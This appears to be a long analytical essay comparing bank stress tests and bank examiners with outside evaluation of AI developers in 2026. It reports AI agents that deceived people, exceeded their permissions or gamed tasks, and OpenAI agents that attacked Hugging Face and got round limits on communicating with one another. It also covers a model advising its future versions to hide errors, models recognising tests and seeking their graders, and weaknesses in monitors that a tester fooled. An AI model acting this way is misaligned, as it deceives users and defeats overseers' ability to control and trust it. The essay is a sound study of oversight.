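The reply is persuasive about what supervisors should investigate but much weaker about when they should stop a company. An official who wants to delay a release has to explain what is wrong and what the developer must do to fix it. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners saw an $18 billion shortfall and still accepted management's explanation. An AI supervisor with a worrying but ambiguous test result would have no such figure to cite and would face a richer, probably better-informed company.

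Much would depend on whether the supervisor must show that a model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe. When the evidence is uncertain, the first rule favours release and the second favours delay, perhaps for a long time. Under the second rule, officials could hold back a harmless product without ever being proved wrong. A law that simply told supervisors to use their judgement would leave the choice of rule to the officials in charge at the time.

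Judgement also improves with experience, and bank examiners have seen many loans go bad. An AI supervisor would have few serious accidents to learn from. Near misses could help, but supervisors can't rely on companies to report them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a 2026 incident involving the software repository RubyGems, and suggests that unclear wording in European law may be partly responsible.

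Even without a measure of safety, supervisors could usefully check whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, whether its logs are complete, and whether one executive could turn off the monitoring. These checks concern procedure, as did most of the 31 findings that were open when Silicon Valley Bank failed. A developer could pass every check and still release a dangerous model.

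## What a stress test of an AI developer would measure

A bank stress test has six parts and ends with a capital ratio that officials can compare with a legal minimum. Today's tests of AI developers have counterparts to only some of those parts.

| Part | Large American bank | AI developer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common scenario | One hypothetical recession for every bank | Each evaluator writes its own tests |
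| Official model | Equations that turn the recession into losses | No standard method; evaluators run the AI model itself |
| Measured quantity | Common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | Many scores with no common unit |
| Pass mark | A minimum ratio of 4.5 per cent | Thresholds in companies' own safety policies |
| Automatic consequence | A higher capital requirement | Usually the company's own decision |
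| Publication | Results for each bank | Reports by companies and evaluators, sometimes redacted |

Bank supervisors need equations because they cannot put a real bank through a recession. An evaluator can give a real AI model a simulated task and watch what it does, which removes a large source of error. But the result still depends on the software around the model, called a harness, which OpenAI says affects how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. It also depends on how much time evaluators have. Some outside evaluators have less than a week with a model before its release, while others have more than 20 working days. A common test would have to standardize the harness and the time allowed as well as the tasks.

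A stress test would also need a timetable. The Federal Reserve tests banks once a year, but the UK AI Security Institute has suggested testing AI models whenever their risks may have changed. That could be when a model in training beats the previous best on general tests, when a developer adds a tool such as web search, or when outside research gives users new ways to get more out of a model. Testing after such changes would catch them sooner than an annual test, but it would be harder to compare companies tested months apart. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on its tests since November 2023 in areas important to national security and public safety. Trends across many models show how quickly the technology is advancing, but not whether a particular company is ready for it.

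The closest equivalent to a pass mark is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessments particularly valuable when a model approaches or reaches a threshold. A bank with too little capital fails its test, but a model that crosses a threshold may still be safe to use if its safeguards are good enough, so officials would have to test those as well.

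There is also no agreement on what should follow a bad result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that rules based on tests should halt development if a test reveals unacceptable danger, or if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests, such as that the testers brought out everything the model can do. Since they think nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, a strict version of their rule might stop a lot of work at once. A milder rule, closer to the stress capital buffer, would limit how many AI agents a developer could run internally until its result improved.

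### Nothing plays the role of capital

Bank stress tests measure capital, which absorbs losses of every kind. AI developers have no equivalent reserve, and this is the largest gap in the comparison. Insurance could pay the victims of a modest accident, but no fund could reverse an epidemic that someone had started with a model's help.

One possible substitute for capital is the number of hours a skilled team needs to get past a model's safeguards. Another is the gap between what a company's AI agents could do if they misbehaved and what its controls could stop. Like capital, this gap represents how much worse things could get before the defences failed. But evaluators measure the agents' abilities in tasks completed and the controls in incidents caught, and nobody knows how to subtract one from the other.

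The time a company takes to notice and stop an incident is easier to measure. In a hypothetical exercise, officials run the same simulated incident at three developers on a day few staff know in advance. A human tester, standing in for an AI agent, begins harmless but unauthorised work on each developer's systems. Officials record how long staff take to notice the work and then to stop all of it, and what share of agents' activity the developer monitors. If the tester works in an unmonitored area, nobody notices, and officials end the exercise after ten days (240 hours).

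| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activity monitored | 95% | 60% | 90% |
| Hours to detect, if monitored | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Further hours to contain | 30 | 5 | 8 |
| Total hours, if monitored | 36 | 6 | 12 |
| Average hours over all activity | 46.2 | 99.6 | 34.8 |

Developer B's average is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 240 = 99.6 hours. It responds fastest but has the worst average, because its staff cannot see 40 per cent of what its agents do. With a pass mark of 48 hours, A and C pass and B fails.

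But the ten-day limit is arbitrary. If officials ended the exercise after three days, the averages would fall to 37.8 hours for A, 32.4 for B and 18 for C. All three would pass, and B would do better than A. The choice of a loss rate could likewise decide whether the invented bank passed. Bank supervisors can base that choice on decades of loan losses, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents.

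A developer could also raise its score by monitoring a lot of routine activity while leaving a few powerful agents unwatched. To discourage this, officials could give more weight to agents with access to sensitive systems, much as capital rules give more weight to risky loans. Developers would then have a reason to understate how sensitive their agents' access is.

Whoever designs the test would also have to define detection. OpenAI's engineers saw the unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, about two months before they understood it, so the company's score would depend on which of those dates counted as detection.

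### METR's review of four companies

The closest real exercise to such a stress test is the one behind METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how the companies used those models internally. METR asked what the companies' agents could do, whether the agents would attempt something harmful, and whether the safeguards would stop them.

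METR judged agents' ability using six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and eight open-ended challenges. Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR assessed the agents' behaviour mainly from incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.

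The test of safeguards came closest to the invented exercise. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But these monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that such models would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

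METR judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents working without human knowledge or permission). It also judged that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the coming months. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July fits this forecast, but it did not test the claim about active investigations, because OpenAI had not yet understood what its engineers had seen in May.

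METR's review resembles a bank stress test in that it asked the same questions of several firms and could be repeated. It also covered the companies' procedures, which a test of one model before release would miss. But METR presents its main conclusions for the four companies together, sets no pass mark and requires no response. Those conclusions also depend on METR having noticed any dangerous tendencies in the models. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, argues that existing tests give only weak support to this kind of claim, whether made by METR or Anthropic.

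METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes making such reviews a standing arrangement. They would assess what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research. The next exercise, from August to October 2026, covered one company, Anthropic, and studied how fast it was developing its systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. One sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). By contrast, sceptics of the Federal Reserve's stress test have figures for each bank that they can dispute.

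### When the answers leak

An AI model learns from so much text that its developer can include a test's leaked questions and answers by accident. The model may then pass without being able to solve similar problems it has not seen. A bank, by contrast, has to study a published stress test to exploit it.

This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults for AI models to repair, which OpenAI released in August 2024. The faults came from public code, so the human programmers' solutions were already online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce details of some problems or the original solutions. Google's model reproduced one solution when given only the problem's identification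 number.

OpenAI also audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Many of the automatic checks required details missing from the instructions, so they rejected correct repairs. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled the missing detail from the software's release notes.

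OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too. Keeping tests private would help prevent answers from leaking, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to find faulty checks. Officials could let independent reviewers check the questions in confidence, and publish each set after retiring it.

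Keeping test questions private is difficult if the test runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can record whatever the evaluator sends. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that evaluators need to protect their questions just as developers need to protect their models. New questions can also be expensive. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a responsible test of whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and hostile governments also bid for it.

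### When the model recognises the test

A model may also detect that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions. The situation may be too neat, or the files may look like part of an exercise. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, the result is misleading.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in 0.8 × 10 = 8 per cent of them. If its successor has the same tendency but recognises 90 per cent of tests, they will see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent, even though the new model is no safer in use.

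In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported that special training had reduced covert misbehaviour such as lying and sabotage. Across 26 tests, the rate for OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But some of this improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, while adding awareness made it less common. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

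Hobbhahn also reports that awareness of being tested rose from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, to 20.6 per cent in experimental models. Some models searched for the programs that would grade them. However, Apollo had said in March 2025 that Sonnet 3.7 "often" recognised tests of its behaviour, so the rate evidently depends on the test and on how researchers count. Evaluators can most easily spot awareness when a model mentions it in its written reasoning, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

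Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' reasoning readable to people and strengthening safeguards that apply after release. Evaluators can also rely less on staged tests. METR gave more weight to incidents from ordinary use, and its researcher at Anthropic tested the monitors without needing a model to behave naturally.

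The banking argument for secrecy therefore applies only partly to AI. Hiding the questions in an AI test is useful for much the same reason as hiding the Federal Reserve's equations, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. But secrecy cannot stop a model from detecting that a new test is artificial, a problem with no real equivalent in a bank's loans. Officials also gain little by hiding the general method, because if a developer knows they will simulate unauthorised work by its agents, its main way to prepare is to improve its monitoring.

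### Dangers that arise before the final model

Most outside tests examine the version of a model that a developer is about to release. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that such tests could not have caught the danger behind the Hugging Face attack, because that danger arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. OpenAI's account supports the first point. The model responsible was a research model that the company had begun training in May or June and did not intend to release, so it would not have had a release test.

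Apollo Research had made a broader argument in July in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). It is worried about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developer. A finished model could escape detection if it chose carefully when to misbehave and evaluators could not follow its reasoning. The same goals might be easier to see in an earlier checkpoint.

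The developer's fixes could also hide evidence of a problem. If staff notice alarming reasoning during training and respond by training the model on more acceptable examples, its reasoning may improve while its goals stay the same. Each fix may be sensible, but after many of them an evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot easily tell whether the problem is gone.

Apollo proposes starting with tests of checkpoints, which the developer could run itself before sending the results to an outside evaluator. With deeper access, evaluators would inspect the training data to check whether training had rewarded the bad behaviour. They would also review a record of what staff saw during training and how they responded. Inspecting the data would expose some of the company's most valuable secrets, so Apollo suggests practising on old training runs or small portions of the data. The staff record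 is less sensitive but harder to judge, because nobody knows how much corrective training is too much.

Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it knows of no case of a schemer emerging outside experiments. It also plans to do these assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers accepting them. The Hugging Face case is good evidence for paying attention to models before release, but weaker evidence for Apollo's methods. OpenAI's agents had found ways around restrictions on communicating with one another, and someone reading the network records might have noticed this without testing a checkpoint or inspecting the training data.

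Periodic tests still make it easier to compare companies than permanent evaluation teams at each company do. An evaluator who follows one developer's training runs may not know whether that developer's monitoring is worse than its rivals'. Dedicated teams of bank examiners had this problem before 2008. Periodic tests also need fewer people, which matters because METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

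Officials could answer part of Apollo's objection by testing the most capable model inside each company on a given date, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR did much the same in February and March 2026. A model test in March could not have covered a model that began training in May, but a simulated incident could have shown whether OpenAI's staff would understand unauthorised traffic when they saw it.

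## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI developers to slow how fast they improve their models. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access to a company, and he committed Anthropic to admitting some regardless of what other companies did. He cited bank examiners as a precedent, but the law requires banks to admit examiners, whereas Anthropic would choose its evaluators and still had to negotiate the terms with them.

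Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would match the offer. Both companies promised to give evaluators access like an employee's and to let them publish findings. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

OpenAI soon added conditions. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported on 22 September that the company had published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the developer time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers often do the same for software companies, because describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify when the finding concerns the company's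 conduct, such as a test that managers chose to skip.

The evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter: independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Three weeks after the pledges, the companies were negotiating for much more control than their chief executives had described. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer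 from working at another at the same time.

The fear is reasonable, since bank supervisors have leaked secrets, as the New York Fed employee did to his friend at Goldman Sachs. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If an evaluator concludes that a model has become riskier because its developer found a new way for it to remember earlier work, she can hardly explain why without describing the method, which a competitor could then copy. A person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

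Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that the account did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

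The report relies on anonymous sources, but Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. One source said Anthropic had already softened its position by 8 October. The terms Anthropic announced a week later fit both accounts, because they gave one trusted organisation the freedom Amodei had promised and required newcomers to seek approval.

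### What METR can do at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had admitted six METR employees. They have company laptops and office space, and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, meaning the risk that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customers' data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (their internal design) as still off limits.

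Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share even this information, after an internal review, when an assessment depends on it. Since METR's access is compared to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, METR will not necessarily see information that Anthropic keeps from those teams.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the same three off-limits subjects. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text, so readers would know that the two disagree but not who is right.

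Redactions can still remove a lot, as they did from METR's study of Anthropic's pace of development, which began before these terms.

Only METR has these rights so far. Anthropic is building a system with three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can dispute in public. The top tier adds access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

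A trial period is a sensible way to find out whether an evaluator can keep secrets. But an evaluator that hopes to move beyond the trial writes its first reports for the company that will decide whether it can. A bank examiner's access to loan files does not depend on whether the bank approves of the examiner's reports.

To prevent leaks, METR's six staff also work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees. This partly addresses the companies' worry about information reaching rivals, because METR also assesses OpenAI. But it removes much of the advantage of having one organisation assess both companies, which is comparing them as a horizontal review would. If the team found a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring, it could not simply tell METR colleagues at OpenAI to look for the same weakness until it had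 published the finding.

### Accenture, Goodfire and other business with the developer

In September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two companies had settled what Faculty would see or how it would report. The planned work includes testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses and checking whether they behave as intended. In October Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as being at an early stage, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

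The appointment is awkward because Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its statement that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may meet that standard as written. A stricter standard would exclude any evaluator with something to lose by displeasing the developer, as a partner in a project of that size clearly has. Accenture's evaluators might also have to judge safeguards that their colleagues helped build.

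The same argument arose in accounting. Auditors used to sell consulting to the companies whose accounts they checked, and after Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred them from providing many of those services to listed companies they audited. A similar rule for AI would let Accenture help build Anthropic's safeguards or assess them, but not both. Some critics quoted by Tom's Hardware go further and think that only government regulation will work, because private auditing has conflicts of interest. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people trust what they report, so independence and transparency are critical.

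Accenture can supply many people quickly, while METR has struggled to recruit. This is a good reason to hire Accenture to run tests that other people have designed, because someone else can repeat the tests and check the results. It is a weaker reason to rely on Accenture's judgement about whether a model is safe enough.

OpenAI has a similar problem with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, since the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Such work may make the models safer, but it is more like hiring a good engineer than admitting an examiner.

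METR avoids these conflicts by taking no money from AI companies. According to Tom's Hardware, it relies on donations from individuals and foundations, and on public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Transluce, a nonprofit research group that will assess OpenAI, is also working without payment. Taking money from the companies it oversees need not compromise an overseer. American banks pay fees to the OCC, but a bank cannot cut its fee because it dislikes an examiner's findings. A developer that pays an evaluator directly, however, can decline to hire it again.

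### Two trials at OpenAI in the summer

OpenAI had admitted outside researchers twice before it announced its programme. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. OpenAI first offered them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. The researchers received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, Reuters reports.

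The researchers did better here than the examiners at JPMorgan, who had failed to notice that some monthly reports never came. But the researchers could only ask OpenAI for the missing transcripts. If the company had refused, they would have had to publish without them or withdraw.

Three people worked on site for six days, at most 18 person-days in total, and had far more material than they could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. The three stood by their conclusions and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

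The other trial ran from 21 July to 11 August and covered the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building.

The two outside evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One could have let an agent keep hundreds of its actions out of the monitoring system. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. The evaluators found these problems in three weeks, which is good evidence that access to internal code is useful, because someone who could only send questions to a finished model would have had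 little chance of finding a flaw in the company's monitoring.

OpenAI said it had since repaired every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs. Bank examiners normally test a repair before they close a finding. Without that step, the public has a credible outside account of the vulnerabilities but only OpenAI's word that they were fixed.

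The public also learned few details. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose that it had redacted anything. METR had secured better terms earlier in the year, when it reviewed the internal agents of four developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement lets readers know whether they are missing something important without revealing company secrets.

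### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each has its own subject and terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six researchers for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; probably also its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run |
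| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will also publish some findings |

Apollo has the most precise assignment, which is to look for evidence against four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted subversion while working inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. A recent OpenAI finding gives reason to check. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and breaches of safety requirements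 from users.

Apollo can test the claims by reading relevant code and data, seeing which behaviour training rewarded, and questioning intermediate versions of a model. This is much of the early access Apollo argued for in July. The access covers only the models, periods and claims agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can also withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo would find it hard to enforce that promise, since it might not know what OpenAI had withheld or be able to judge the stated reason.

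METR's assignment concerns reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt tasks and rewards it for success. METR will examine one model's training run, sampling intermediate versions of the model, records of its attempts and warnings from OpenAI's monitors, to look for misbehaviour that the company missed. It can choose what to investigate within that run. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than this, as Mother Jones points out. METR is also due to test the monitors again, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that METR and OpenAI were still discussing the scope of that work.

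Transluce will assess the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A broader assessment is due in 2027, when Transluce also hopes to study how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

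OpenAI has more say over its evaluators than a bank has over its examiners. It must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. It also selects which of its own staff Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR. An engineer therefore cannot give Apollo embarrassing information in confidence. This makes the programme worse at uncovering such information than an ordinary bank examination, in which examiners question the people who made the loans.

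Transluce takes disagreements first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. Transluce can also approach the committee directly and will give it an unredacted copy of the findings, so some people above OpenAI's managers will read material withheld from the public. But those people belong to the organisation under assessment, and Transluce cannot appeal to any outside body.

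### What would happen to an embarrassing finding

An example shows how the contracts differ. Suppose an assessor finds that a developer's monitors missed 30 per cent of an unreleased model's simulated misbehaviour, and an engineer tells the assessor that managers have known this for months.

METR's team at Anthropic could publish both facts, because they concern the company's risks and practices. Anthropic could remove a detail about the model's architecture, and METR could object. If SecureBio learned the same things during its review, it would need Anthropic's permission to publish any of them.

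At OpenAI, Apollo could publish its conclusion about the monitors, but OpenAI could ask it to leave out some supporting evidence. Apollo could not publish what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. A careful reader might then suspect a problem without learning what it was.

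Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce had seen the failure only in the unreleased model, it could not have published anything about it and would have had to take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind the Hugging Face attack. An assessor working on these terms could have found the danger in advance and been unable to warn anyone outside OpenAI.

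### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Altman promised access like an employee's, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. She said an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack account would struggle to do an ordinary job. Reading messages also lets an outsider find problems that nobody thought to mention in an interview.

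Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion but gives OpenAI more credit. He considers all four organisations good choices and is glad that OpenAI acted without being forced to. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord it signed in September, which calls for independent evaluation without saying how to do it. He thinks OpenAI may well have met that commitment, but that it seemed to be retreating from Altman's earlier one by leaving it out. Mother Jones is harsher and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much. The magazine discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI and the assessors themselves announced the terms it criticises.

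In its defence, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved group. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Altman set no date, so a sympathetic reader could see the pilots as a first step.

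Nobody can yet rule out that reading, but the November terms do not fulfill the September promise. They fall further short on access to people than on access to models. For some questions about training, Apollo and METR will have evidence that outsiders have rarely seen, but they will have much less chance of coming across a problem they were not already looking for.

Anthropic has come closer, but only with METR, which has access to staff and internal tools and the right to publish, with some exceptions. SecureBio's access does not meet Amodei's standard of publication "without editorial control", and OpenAI's assessors have more freedom to publish than SecureBio does. A company that advertises employee-like access should therefore say how many evaluators have it.

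### How these arrangements compare with a bank examiner's position

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | A government agency | Anthropic chooses the organisation | OpenAI chooses the organisations and approves Transluce's staff |
| Who pays | The agency, partly from fees that banks must pay | Donors and public bodies | Donors and public bodies for METR; Transluce takes no payment but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
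| Access | The bank's records, systems and people | Close to that of the internal risk teams, with three exceptions | Agreed models, records and questions |
| Power to compel | Can demand records and, through enforcement, order changes | None | None |
| Publication | Findings are secret by law; final enforcement orders are generally public | Publishes without veto, subject to narrow redactions | Publish their conclusions, subject to wider limits |
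| Who can end it | The bank cannot | Anthropic entered it voluntarily | Pilots of six weeks and four months for Transluce and Apollo; OpenAI decides whether to extend them |

The table supports both the usual criticism of METR's position, that it relies on Anthropic for its desk, documents and future access, and the usual defence, that it can speak publicly. Bank examiners have the authority to stay and give orders, but they cannot speak publicly about what they find.

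Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He says the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic because whole teams supervise large banks, using procedures tested over decades. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the internal documents, and thinks something important will go unread.

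A single large bank examination can occupy a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, or 72 to 144 person-weeks. Six METR staff working all year could do about as much work as two to four such examinations require. Apollo's six researchers will work about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI over four months, roughly enough for one examination. However, a bank the size of JPMorgan has many more employees and lines of business than an AI developer, and a large staff of examiners did not prevent its trading losses.

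Six people can be enough to investigate a few chosen questions well, but not to give a general assurance that the company is safe. Their silence on a subject does not imply approval. METR has said that its report will describe the limits of its scope and access. The report would be more useful if it also listed what the team chose not to examine.

The evaluators' closeness to the firm is harder to judge. METR's staff share an office and tools with the people they assess, and Anthropic encourages its employees to treat them almost as colleagues. Like resident bank examiners, they may come to see things as the firm does. But working this closely also lets outsiders hear when someone has cut a test short. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another commentator in the same article, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

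METR's record offers some reassurance. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and said that the section on AI research and development did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models, and METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked a way AI could substantially speed up research. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the best access of any evaluator, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

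An American bank examiner would have broken the secrecy rules by publishing a review like that, so METR has an advantage here over the officials on whom Amodei modelled its role.

A published criticism works only if someone acts on it. METR's review did not oblige Anthropic to change its conclusion or delay a model, while a bank with a supervisory finding must at least submit a plan and expect examiners to return. Publication may prompt customers, investors or legislators to act, and it gives other researchers an argument to check. It is much less useful against an urgent danger, when the evaluator needs someone to stop a model the same day.

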